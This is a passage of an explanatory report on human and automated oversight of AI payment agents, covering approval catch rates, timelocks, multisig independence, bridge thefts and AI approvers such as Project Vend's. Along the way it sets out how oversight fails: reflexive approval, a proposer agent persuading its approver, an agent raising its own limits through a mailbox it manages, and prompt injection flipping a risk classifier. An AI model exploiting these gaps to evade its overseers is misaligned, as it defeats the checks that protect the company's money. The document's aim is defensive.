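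A guardian delays a legitimate payment only if it cancels the payment by mistake. The company then has to approve the payment again and wait out the full timelock. A thief with the guardian's key could block payments but not steal anything. The rules for replacing a guardian are harder to get right. If two signers can remove the guardian immediately, a thief who has deceived both can have it removed before attempting the theft. If the guardian can veto its own removal, the company may never be able to replace a bad one. One solution is to make the removal wait out the timelock and let the signers override the veto if they all agree.

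The agent that proposes payments can safely be allowed to withdraw its own proposals, because withdrawing one moves no money. It shouldn't be the only party able to do so, since it may not recognize its own mistakes.

### Approved at noon, paid at noon the next day

Suppose Ana and Ben's agent proposes to pay a design studio 30,000 USDC for a new website. Ana and Ben approve the payment at noon on Tuesday. The wallet holds the money for 24 hours, and the approval lapses at 6 p.m. on Wednesday if nobody has executed the payment by then. The company's bookkeeper is the guardian.

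| What is wrong | What could reveal it before noon on Wednesday | Does the delay help? |
|---|---|---|
| The company already paid this invoice last week | The bookkeeper reconciles the accounts on Tuesday afternoon | Yes |
| The studio withdraws the invoice | The studio sends an email at 3 p.m. on Tuesday | Yes, if whoever reads the email tells the bookkeeper |
| A thief forged the invoice | Someone phones the real studio on Wednesday morning | Yes, if anyone makes the call |
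| The agent entered a wrong address | The address book, which Ana and Ben could have checked on Tuesday | Only if someone looks again |
| The website will not work | Nothing, because the studio delivers it next month | No |
| The studio's discount ends on Tuesday evening | The invoice states the deadline | No, the delay loses the discount |

The delay helps if new information arrives during those 24 hours or someone rechecks the old information. Suppose there is a 50% chance that evidence of a particular error turns up in time, a 40% chance that someone then connects it to the waiting payment, and a 90% chance that this person reaches the bookkeeper before noon. The chance of stopping the payment is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 18%. Extending the delay to a week might raise the first figure to 80% and the result to about 29%. But if nobody watches the queue, the second figure is zero, and a delay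 of any length only postpones the payment to the thief with the forged invoice.

The company therefore has to decide who receives an alert when a payment enters the queue, and who takes over when that person is away. The alert should not go through a mailbox that the agent manages. The company should also count the delay in working hours, because a 24-hour delay that starts at noon on Friday ends on Saturday, when perhaps nobody is working. At Bangladesh Bank, the fraudulent orders went out at the start of its weekend.

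If the company delayed all of an agent's 1,000 daily payments, a bookkeeper who spent one minute checking each would need almost 17 hours. The company could instead delay only large payments, payments to new recipients and changes to the wallet's settings, which might leave the bookkeeper with 20 items to check.

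## How often human approvers catch a bad request

A delay gives the bookkeeper a second chance to stop a payment that Ana and Ben approved by mistake, but it would be better if they had refused it. An approver's catch rate is the share of bad requests that the approver refuses. In experiments with AI agents in 2026, catch rates ranged from about 14% to 76%, depending on what the screen showed, how rare the bad requests were and what else people were doing.

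### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. In its newer auto mode, a classifier that sorts actions into safe and dangerous makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares user approval with auto mode.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

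The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Both stopped 137, and neither stopped 110. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw just one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

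Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in this result, and it published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It also reports that, among real sessions its safety system had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

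The experiment also involved coding commands rather than payments. A developer who wants to finish a task may see an approval prompt as an interruption, while approving payments is part of a finance director's job. The testers also had none of their own files at risk. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a company's approvers would catch a forged invoice, but it shows how little protection a prompt can give when it interrupts other work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, says that for someone who checks every action carefully, the classifier is "arguably a regression".

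### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The earlier figure, from March 2026, was 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

The approval rate depends on the share of requests that are bad (*p*), the catch rate (*c*) and the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses (*f*).

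approval rate = 1 − pc − (1 − p)f

Suppose an agent submits 10,000 requests, of which 100 are bad.

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, refuses no good requests | 90 | 0 | 99.1% |
| Catches 13.6%, refuses no good requests | about 14 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Catches 13.6%, refuses 3% of good requests | about 14 | 297 | 96.9% |

The first reviewer is excellent and the second is nearly useless, but their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. The third lets through as many bad requests as the second, despite having the lowest approval rate.

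Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This suggests they read plans more closely than commands. But a user may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% is not a catch rate either.

Interviews suggest that some approvals involve no review. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described approving commands without examining them, and remaining active in a session without thinking about its content. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey and interview study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A payment product that stops asking about a supplier because the user has approved it ten times might therefore be treating careless approvals as a considered preference.

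A company can measure the catch rate by planting known bad requests. Out of 20 planted requests, the first reviewer in the table would refuse about 18 and the second about 3. It takes more tests to distinguish reviewers whose catch rates are closer. For a reviewer who catches half, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 tests and 7 points with 200.

### Approving an agent's purchases and invoices

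Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to decide on every action refused 59.6% of these overreaching actions. Twelve of them let the agent add $12 of travel insurance that nobody had asked for, and 11 let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass. Some of these approvals may not have been lapses, since the money was imaginary and some people may have decided that insurance was a good idea.

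*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the approval screen affects how often people catch bad requests. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and procurement. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice lines into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so an approver can spot the problem only from the file's history.

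Each participant used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
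| The same facts, organized around a statement of the action's overall effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the overall effect seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be chance.

Reviewing requests takes longer with the better screens. For 1,000 payments a day, review would take about four and a half hours with the first screen and more than nine with the last. People also refused more good requests as the screens improved. If the last screen's rates held for 10,000 requests, 1% of them bad, the reviewer would stop about 76 of the 100 bad requests and about 1,400 of the 9,900 good ones.

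Those rates probably wouldn't hold in practice, because reviewing was the participants' whole task in both studies and bad requests were common, making up 7 of 18 requests in one study and half in the other. Anthropic's testers had other work to do and met one dangerous command in a session. The studies differ in too many ways to tell whether distraction or rarity mattered more, but psychologists have studied each separately.

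### Habit, rarity and trust in the machine

People who see the same kind of prompt repeatedly come to accept it without thinking, a process called habituation. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell as evidence that people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Qin and Duan describe earlier research in which many cryptocurrency users similarly treated signing prompts as routine confirmations and clicked through them.

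Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command whose effect on the files was hard to work out. Some reports had both problems. Frequent, unclear prompts can therefore leave a company with fewer reviews.

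People are worse at finding something when it is rare, even if they are looking for it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes it mainly to a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target, while their ability to tell targets from other items stays about the same.

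A simplified example shows why a sensible payment reviewer might make the same change. Suppose the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each payment is. The impressions of good and bad payments form two bell curves of equal width, with centers three standard deviations apart. If half of all payments are bad, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by refusing every payment that seems more suspicious than the midpoint between the two centers. This catches 93% of the bad payments and refuses 7% of the good ones.

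If only 100 of 10,000 payments are bad, a reviewer with the same threshold still catches 93 of them but also refuses about 661 good payments. To make as few mistakes as possible, the reviewer should raise the threshold until they refuse only about 12 good payments, but they then catch only 49 bad ones. Total mistakes fall from 668 to 63, while the number of bad payments that get through rises from 7 to 51.

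The original threshold is the better choice if letting through a bad payment costs about 99 times as much as holding up a good one. That could easily be true when a phone call would clear up the doubt. A company that counts its approvers' mistakes without weighting them by cost, or that hears only suppliers' complaints about delays, therefore encourages approvers to use the wrong threshold.

Feedback can have the same effect. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after each answer whether they had been right. After thousands of confirmations that nothing was wrong, they came to expect nothing wrong. An approver may come to expect the same when payments go through week after week without complaint.

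Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Finding a shape in an image is different from reading an invoice, but Caruso and colleagues also describe an experiment closer to checking one document against another, in which people compared pairs of unfamiliar faces. People who received feedback missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare.

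A third cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Someone approving a payment proposal always sees the agent's decision first, because the agent has already chosen the payee and the amount.

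The agent's choice can also limit which options people consider. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as misleading default options. Supervision made people less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks. But one participant said of a product the agent had picked, "I did not even see other ones." An approver who considers only the proposed purchase can judge whether it is acceptable, but may not notice a cheaper one.

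### When the second check repeats the first

Hospitals have tried to solve a similar problem by having a second nurse check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse verifies the medicine and dose without being influenced by the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as what the dose should be.

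In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, and nurses completed one for 93.5% of them. But the check was independent for only 36 doses (1.0%). For 92.5% it was primed, meaning that one nurse had given the other information that could influence the check.

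Where policy required double-checking, the checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors in the study (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), though a modest benefit remains possible. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show how well independent checking works. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were about 29% lower. They may have taken those checks more seriously, but the study was observational, so the doses may also have differed. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

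Nurses had practical reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, calls the primed checks "performative at best". The rules required two signatures, but the wards lacked the staff and time for two separate checks. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the risk was low all made nurses less likely to follow the procedure. They also note that two checkers may each rely on the other, and that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one.

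Ana primes Ben to approve the translator's payment if she sends it to him with the message "1 ETH for the March brochure, looks fine". The agent's summary can prime them both. To check independently, Ben would open the invoice and write down the payee and amount before looking at the proposal.

### Four hundred documents a day

In the American foreclosure scandal of 2010, the volume of documents needing sign-off had grown faster than staff, and mortgage companies had a few employees sign large numbers of them, a practice called "robo-signing". The documents were affidavits, sworn statements of what a borrower owes, which a mortgage company typically files to foreclose on a home through the courts. A judge may rely on an affidavit without hearing a witness.

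In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan, a team leader at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month. About 400 new requests arrived each day, which would leave 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. He estimated that an affidavit took him five to ten minutes, but 400 documents at five minutes each would take more than 33 hours. He said he compared the main figures with the company's computer system but did not read every paragraph or inspect the attached exhibits, and he agreed that he didn't know whether the rest of an affidavit was true. His pay did not depend on how many documents he signed.

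In September 2010 GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states while it reviewed its procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*. The Federal Reserve and three other regulators then examined 14 large mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures. Their April 2011 report found that signers often had not personally checked the documents they signed. The servicers handled between 100 and more than 25,000 foreclosures a month. They put too much emphasis on output and deadlines, and commonly had too few people to review the paperwork. The few internal audits missed the fundamental problems.

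The borrowers in the roughly 2,800 files that examiners sampled were seriously behind on their loans, so approving almost everything would have given the right result in most cases. That may be why the practice lasted. But examiners found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy, was covered by a law protecting military personnel or had qualified for a trial loan modification. A real review could have caught these cases. Some affidavits also misstated the debt, usually by less than $500, and nearly half of those errors went against the borrower.

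### Asking people less often

One remedy is to replace many small approvals with a few larger ones. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people engage more with substantial decisions. However, decisions can be too large. In an experiment with 48 people in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Before the experiment, users had been dissatisfied with checking everything at the end.

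A single decision should cover several payments only if they are related. For example, Ana and Ben could review a design studio's contract, budget and bank account together instead of approving its six invoices separately. Approving 50 unrelated payments at once also reduces the number of clicks, but it makes a forged invoice easier to miss.

Another option is to send people only the riskier requests. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, warns that reviewing every action leads to rubber-stamping. It recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to financial transactions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes similar tiers in products from OpenAI and Amazon.

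This helps only if people review the remaining requests more carefully. Suppose a reviewer who sees everything catches a share *c₀* of bad requests. A rule then forwards only some requests, which include a share *s* of the bad ones, and the reviewer catches a share *c₁* of those. The rule improves safety if:

s × c₁ > c₀

If an overwhelmed reviewer catches 13.6% of bad requests and the rule forwards 80% of bad requests, the reviewer must catch more than 17% of those on the shorter list for the rule to stop more bad requests than sending everything would. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and reaches a similar conclusion, that sending everything to that person can be less safe than sending less. This result comes from a model rather than from observing people.

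Yan's experiment suggests that people don't necessarily pay more attention when they have fewer requests to review. A second group of participants had an AI reviewer that approved eight of the 18 actions and sent them the other ten, including all seven that the user hadn't requested. They refused 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the 59.6% refused by participants who reviewed all 18 actions. The shorter list may not have helped because 18 actions were too few to tire anyone. Participants may also have trusted the AI reviewer to have already removed the bad requests.

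The rule can also fail. AWS advises against letting a language model make the final decision about which requests are risky, because a malicious document could cause it to mark a bad request as safe. The company also needs to check a random sample of the requests that nobody reviews, because it can't estimate *s* otherwise.

### Making people look

AWS also recommends recording the reviewer's reasons for each decision. A written reason helps an auditor later, but it can easily become a formality, as the affidavits did in the foreclosure cases. Every affidavit Stephan signed was a sworn statement about the facts, but the text was filled in before it reached him. Reviewers who must give a reason for approval will soon type "OK" or copy a sentence from the agent's summary.

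It is better to require the approver to enter a fact that isn't in the proposal. For example, the approval screen could hide the supplier's account number and require its last four digits from the signed contract. This makes the check partly independent, because the approver hasn't already seen the answer. It takes longer, so a company might reserve it for new suppliers and changed bank details. Zhao and colleagues likewise advise hospitals to require double-checks mainly in higher-risk situations.

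Slowing people down seems to help less. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts to improve detection of rare targets. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the problem, and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help. Studies of having two people search have had conflicting results. An "approve" button that unlocks after ten seconds may therefore make people wait without getting them to review the request any further.

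The evidence for planted tests is better. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell screeners immediately when they have found one. Screeners who score below a standard receive more training. Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a real target in 10% of trials. Adding 50 test trials with feedback to 250 real trials improved detection of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare.

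Later experiments suggested why planting test items works. People behaved as though targets were more common and paid more attention to items that resembled the planted ones. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often the tests included it. A company that plants only duplicate invoices might therefore make its approvers better at spotting duplicates but little better at spotting altered bank details. The tests need to cover each type of bad request the company worries about, and they have to continue, because approvers' expectations may change again when the tests stop.

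A planted payment must also be unable to go through. The payment system can block it after the approver decides and before it reaches the bank. With a multisig wallet, the test must end before the signing device is involved, because a signature on a valid test transaction would be real.

The agent should not help choose the tests or be able to recognize them. The company should tell approvers that tests occur but not when, and record the results separately for each kind of error. If approvers refuse 18 of 20 duplicate invoices but only 4 of 20 invoices with altered bank details, the company knows it needs to call the supplier back when bank details change.

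## Whether approvers fail independently, including software and AI approvers

A company can work out the value of a second approver by multiplying the two approvers' measured miss rates only if they make mistakes independently. In practice, approvers often share an employer, a screen or a source of information, so they may make the same mistakes.

### What a second signature adds

Suppose each signer wrongly approves a bad request with probability 0.2, which is a catch rate of 80%. A payment needs both Ana and Ben, and each reviews it separately. If Ben is no more likely to make a mistake when Ana does, the chance that both wrongly approve is:

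0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

Now suppose the wallet has five signers, all five review the request, and any two can approve it. A bad payment is stopped only if nobody approves it or exactly one person does. The chance of no approvals is 0.8⁵, or 0.3277. The chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 0.4096. The payment therefore goes through with probability:

1 − 0.3277 − 0.4096 = 0.2627, or about 26.3%

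This is worse than having a single signer, because any two of the five people can approve a bad transaction by mistake, and the other three can't stop it by refusing.

The result changes if one refusal stops the transaction. If the signers answer one at a time, a bad payment goes through only if the first two both approve it, so the chance is back to 4%. If all five have to answer before anything moves, the chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Many multisig wallets have no such veto, and objecting only means not signing.

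For a *k*-of-*n* wallet without a veto, where each signer wrongly approves with probability *q*, the general formula is:

P = Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* signers from *n*. The table also shows how often good payments go through if each signer approves 95% of them.

| Signatures needed | Bad payments that go through | Good payments that go through |
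|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 20% | 95% |
| 2-of-2 | 4% | 90.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 10.4% | 99.3% |
| 2-of-5 | 26.3% | over 99.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 5.8% | 99.9% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.5% | 99.6% |

The 5-of-7 wallet beats the 2-of-2 wallet in both columns, but that advantage depends heavily on independence. Suppose that for 5% of bad requests, a common-cause failure such as a false screen makes every signer approve. For the other 95%, the signers err independently as before. Ana and Ben then both approve a bad payment with probability:

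0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.088, or 8.8%

The same fault raises the figure for the 5-of-7 wallet from 0.5% to 5.4%. No number of extra signers can bring it below 5%.

This calculation adds the shared fault to each signer's ordinary mistakes, which raises each signer's total error rate to 24%. If the company had measured a total error rate of 20%, including the shared fault, the chance that Ana and Ben both err would be about 7.4%.

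Approvers can also make the same mistakes without any shared fault, because some bad requests are harder for everyone to spot. Suppose bad requests are split evenly between crude forgeries and skilful ones, and each signer approves 5% of the crude ones and 35% of the skilful ones. Each signer still approves 20% of bad requests overall, but Ana and Ben now both approve the same 6.3%, and nearly all of those are skilful forgeries.

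### Ronin, Harmony and Multichain

Three thefts from blockchain bridges show how far the number of keys can differ from the number of independent approvers. A bridge locks assets on one blockchain and issues equivalents on another, so it can hold a great deal of other people's money.

In March 2022, a thief took 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million USDC from the Ronin bridge, which served the online game Axie Infinity. The loss was about $620 million (Kharif and Shukla, 2022, *Hackers just stole $100 million in crypto from Harmony’s Horizon bridge*). According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, a withdrawal needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine validators, the computers that confirmed its transactions.

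Sky Mavis, the company that made the game, controlled four of the nine validators, one short of the threshold. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, a separate organization associated with the game. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that in November 2021 Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf, to help handle a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. A thief who got into Sky Mavis's systems in March could therefore produce the five signatures needed.

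The bridge could release sums of this size without human review, and Ronin had no system for tracking large outflows. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not make a withdrawal. Fortune (2022) reported that the company then said it would require approval from eight of the nine validators. With that threshold, the same break-in would have left the thief three signatures short, but losing any two validators would have frozen the bridge. Sky Mavis also planned to expand to 21 validators and eventually to more than 100, though new validators make a bridge safer only if other organizations run them.

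In June 2022, thieves took about $100 million from Horizon, a bridge run by the blockchain company Harmony. Sophos' *Harmony blockchain loses nearly $100M due to hacked private keys* says a transfer needed two of five signers, although Kharif and Shukla reported two of four the day after the theft. Harmony said in a statement quoted by Security Affairs that it had stored the keys itself with two layers of encryption, and that no single machine had access to more than one unencrypted key, but the thieves still decrypted enough keys to sign transfers.

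Harmony used separate machines, but the same organization looked after them. Sophos noted that Harmony had not revealed whether both keys were lost for the same reason, so a single fault is less clearly to blame than at Ronin. After the theft, Harmony raised the threshold to four of five. The FBI later attributed the theft to Lazarus, the North Korean group it also blamed for Ronin, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Harmony cryptocurrency bridge* (2023).

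Multichain, a third bridge, used threshold signatures and kept the key shares on several servers. A customer claimed in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), a Singapore High Court case, that Multichain's terms described these servers as "incapable of one-person control". On May 21, 2023, Chinese police took away Multichain's chief executive, Zhao Jun. In a statement that Binance republished, the remaining team said that all the servers ran under Zhao's personal cloud account and that no one on the team could log in.

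On July 7, someone moved more than $127 million out of the bridge. Two days later, Zhao's sister transferred the remaining user assets in one of the bridge's pools to addresses she controlled, which the team described as an attempt to preserve them. Police then detained her too, and Multichain closed. Because Multichain did not take part in the case, the Singapore High Court took its facts mainly from the customer. It made no finding on the merits. But the team's own statement supports the central point that one person's account controlled every share.

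Multichain suffered both a lockout and a theft. The team lost access when Zhao was detained, and anyone who could use Zhao's account could move the money. Customers could not have discovered this dependence on Zhao's account from the blockchain, because a threshold signature doesn't show who holds the key shares.

### Counting separate approvers

A company can look for this problem by listing what each approver depends on. Suppose Ana and Ben's company sets up a 3-of-5 wallet, and the agent proposes payments but has no key. One signer is a co-signing service, an outside company that signs only if a payment passes its own checks.

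| Signer | Employer | Device | Interface | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | The company | Model A | Safe's website | The agent's summary |
| Ben | The company | Model A | Safe's website | The agent's summary |
| Bookkeeper | The company | Model A | Safe's website | The original invoice |
| Outside accountant | An accounting firm | Model B | A separate program | The signed contract |
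| Co-signing service | The service | Its own server | Its own software | The company's list of suppliers |

For each entry that appears more than once, the company counts how many signatures a fault there could produce. If the count reaches the threshold, that fault alone is enough to approve a bad transaction. Here, a fault in the company itself, Model A or Safe's website could produce three signatures, so this wallet could fail because of one false web page, as Bybit's did, even though it has five signers. A fault in the agent's summary could produce only two, but if the agent can also edit the list of suppliers, its mistakes could affect a third signer.

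With a threshold of four, no single fault in the table could produce enough signatures. The company could instead keep the threshold at three and replace Ben with an outsider who uses a different device and interface and reads the original documents. Either change helps more than adding two more employees who use the same website.

The list also has to include powers that don't appear on an organization chart. An IT administrator who can reset every employee's login may be able to act as all of them, and so may anyone who holds backups of several keys. Temporary permissions need an end date because people forget to revoke them. The permission Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis remained in force for about three months after Sky Mavis stopped using it.

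### Fixed rules

Some approvers are software. A policy engine applies the same rules to every payment, and an agent can't persuade it to make an exception. If the rules let an agent pay a printing firm up to $5,000 at a time, the engine will refuse to pay the firm $5,001 or to pay anyone who isn't on its list of approved payees. But it will let the agent pay the firm $4,200 for brochures that nobody ordered. Without a rule against duplicates, it may allow the same payment again the next day.

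Under *ERC-8196*, an Ethereum standard for agents' wallets, for example, the owner registers a policy that lists the permitted actions and contracts, names any blocked contracts, caps the value of each transaction and sets start and end dates. The policy can also include a daily cap. One developer's version runs nine checks in a fixed order before a transaction can go through.

Software that applies a mistaken rule repeats the mistake every time. *ERC-8196* also lets owners reject agents whose risk score is too high. The limit is called "minVerificationScore", but it is the highest score the wallet should accept. The developer warned that a programmer could easily get this backwards, which would disable the check without producing an error. The score comes from an outside provider, so a wrong score could cause wrong decisions in every wallet that relies on it.

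The policy is also only as safe as the procedure for changing it. Under *ERC-8196*, an owner can't edit a registered policy but can register a new one with wider limits. Changing the policy should therefore require at least as many approvals as the largest payment it allows would need, and the agent should have no part in the change.

A policy engine and a human approver work well together because they have different weaknesses, but multiplying their failure rates may overstate the benefit. In the earlier example with crude and skilful forgeries, suppose an engine stops every crude one. Ana and Ben would then approve 6.1% of all bad requests instead of 6.3%, because they already caught nearly all the crude ones. The engine would still save them time, which might help them catch more of the skilful ones. It would help much more on a day when they approved everything without looking.

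### Co-signing services

A co-signing service can run a policy engine on its own computers and withhold its signature if a payment breaks the rules. If the service decodes the transaction itself, a false page on Ana's laptop can't affect its check. It can also detect that a payment is ten times larger than usual. But it has less information about the company than Ana does, and can't confirm that the brochures arrived. If it relies on a description that the agent wrote, its check isn't independent of the agent.

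The co-signing service also adds another point of failure. If every payment needs the service and it is available 99.9% of the time, payments will stop for almost nine hours a year. A 2-of-3 wallet can avoid this with a spare key that the company keeps offline, but whoever holds that key can then help approve a payment without the service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes how an agent may depend on a model, a data provider and a wallet operator, each of which may depend on other companies' software and cloud services. If the agent and the co-signing service use the same cloud provider, one outage could affect both.

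The company should also check who can change the service's rules. If anyone with access to the finance mailbox can reset its password, an agent that manages that mailbox may be able to raise its own limits. If the agent and the service each hold one key to a 2-of-3 wallet, they can pay without human approval, so the service's rules are the only restraint on the agent.

### A manager that ran on the same model

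An AI approver can read an invoice, compare it with a contract and assess whether a purchase makes sense, none of which fixed rules do well. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial of one. Claudius, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude models, ran a small shop for the company's staff. In the second phase, Anthropic added an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Seymour Cash's approval.

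Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though both gave up all the revenue.

The counts don't show how many requests Cash should have refused, so they don't give a catch rate. Anthropic also gave Claudius newer models and better tools during this phase, which makes it hard to isolate Cash's effect. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash. Cash seems to have restricted one kind of generosity while allowing others that cost more per sale.

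One employee proposed a contract that would fix the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Claudius and Cash were both ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents ran on the same underlying model. It also suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful. That trait would be a problem in an approver, who sometimes has to refuse requests.

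The agents also sometimes chatted all night and ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". A proposer that can talk freely with its approver has many chances to persuade it. To limit this, a company could have the approver judge each request in a fresh session and answer only "approve", "refuse" or "ask a person".

In another incident, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff was the new chief executive, and the project's supervisors had to restore Cash to the role. An agent should not be able to decide who its approver is.

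Forcing Claudius to follow a procedure worked better than giving it a manager. Claudius had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them, which Anthropic lists among its most effective changes. Anthropic also never gave Claudius access to a payment interface, so a person still had to check every purchase.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so using another company's model as the approver may not make its errors independent of the proposer's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more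 errors in common, even if they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other's answers. The graders overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own provider, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. An AI approver might similarly accept a payment to the wrong supplier if two suppliers have similar names and it would have confused them too.

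Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, the number of effective votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A correlation of 0 means the judges err independently, and 1 means they always err together. The errors of nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine votes were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

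People also disagree on these questions, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. People's errors were also correlated, but less so, with ten human answers equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The effect on two approvers can be estimated with another formula. If each wrongly approves with probability *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*, then:

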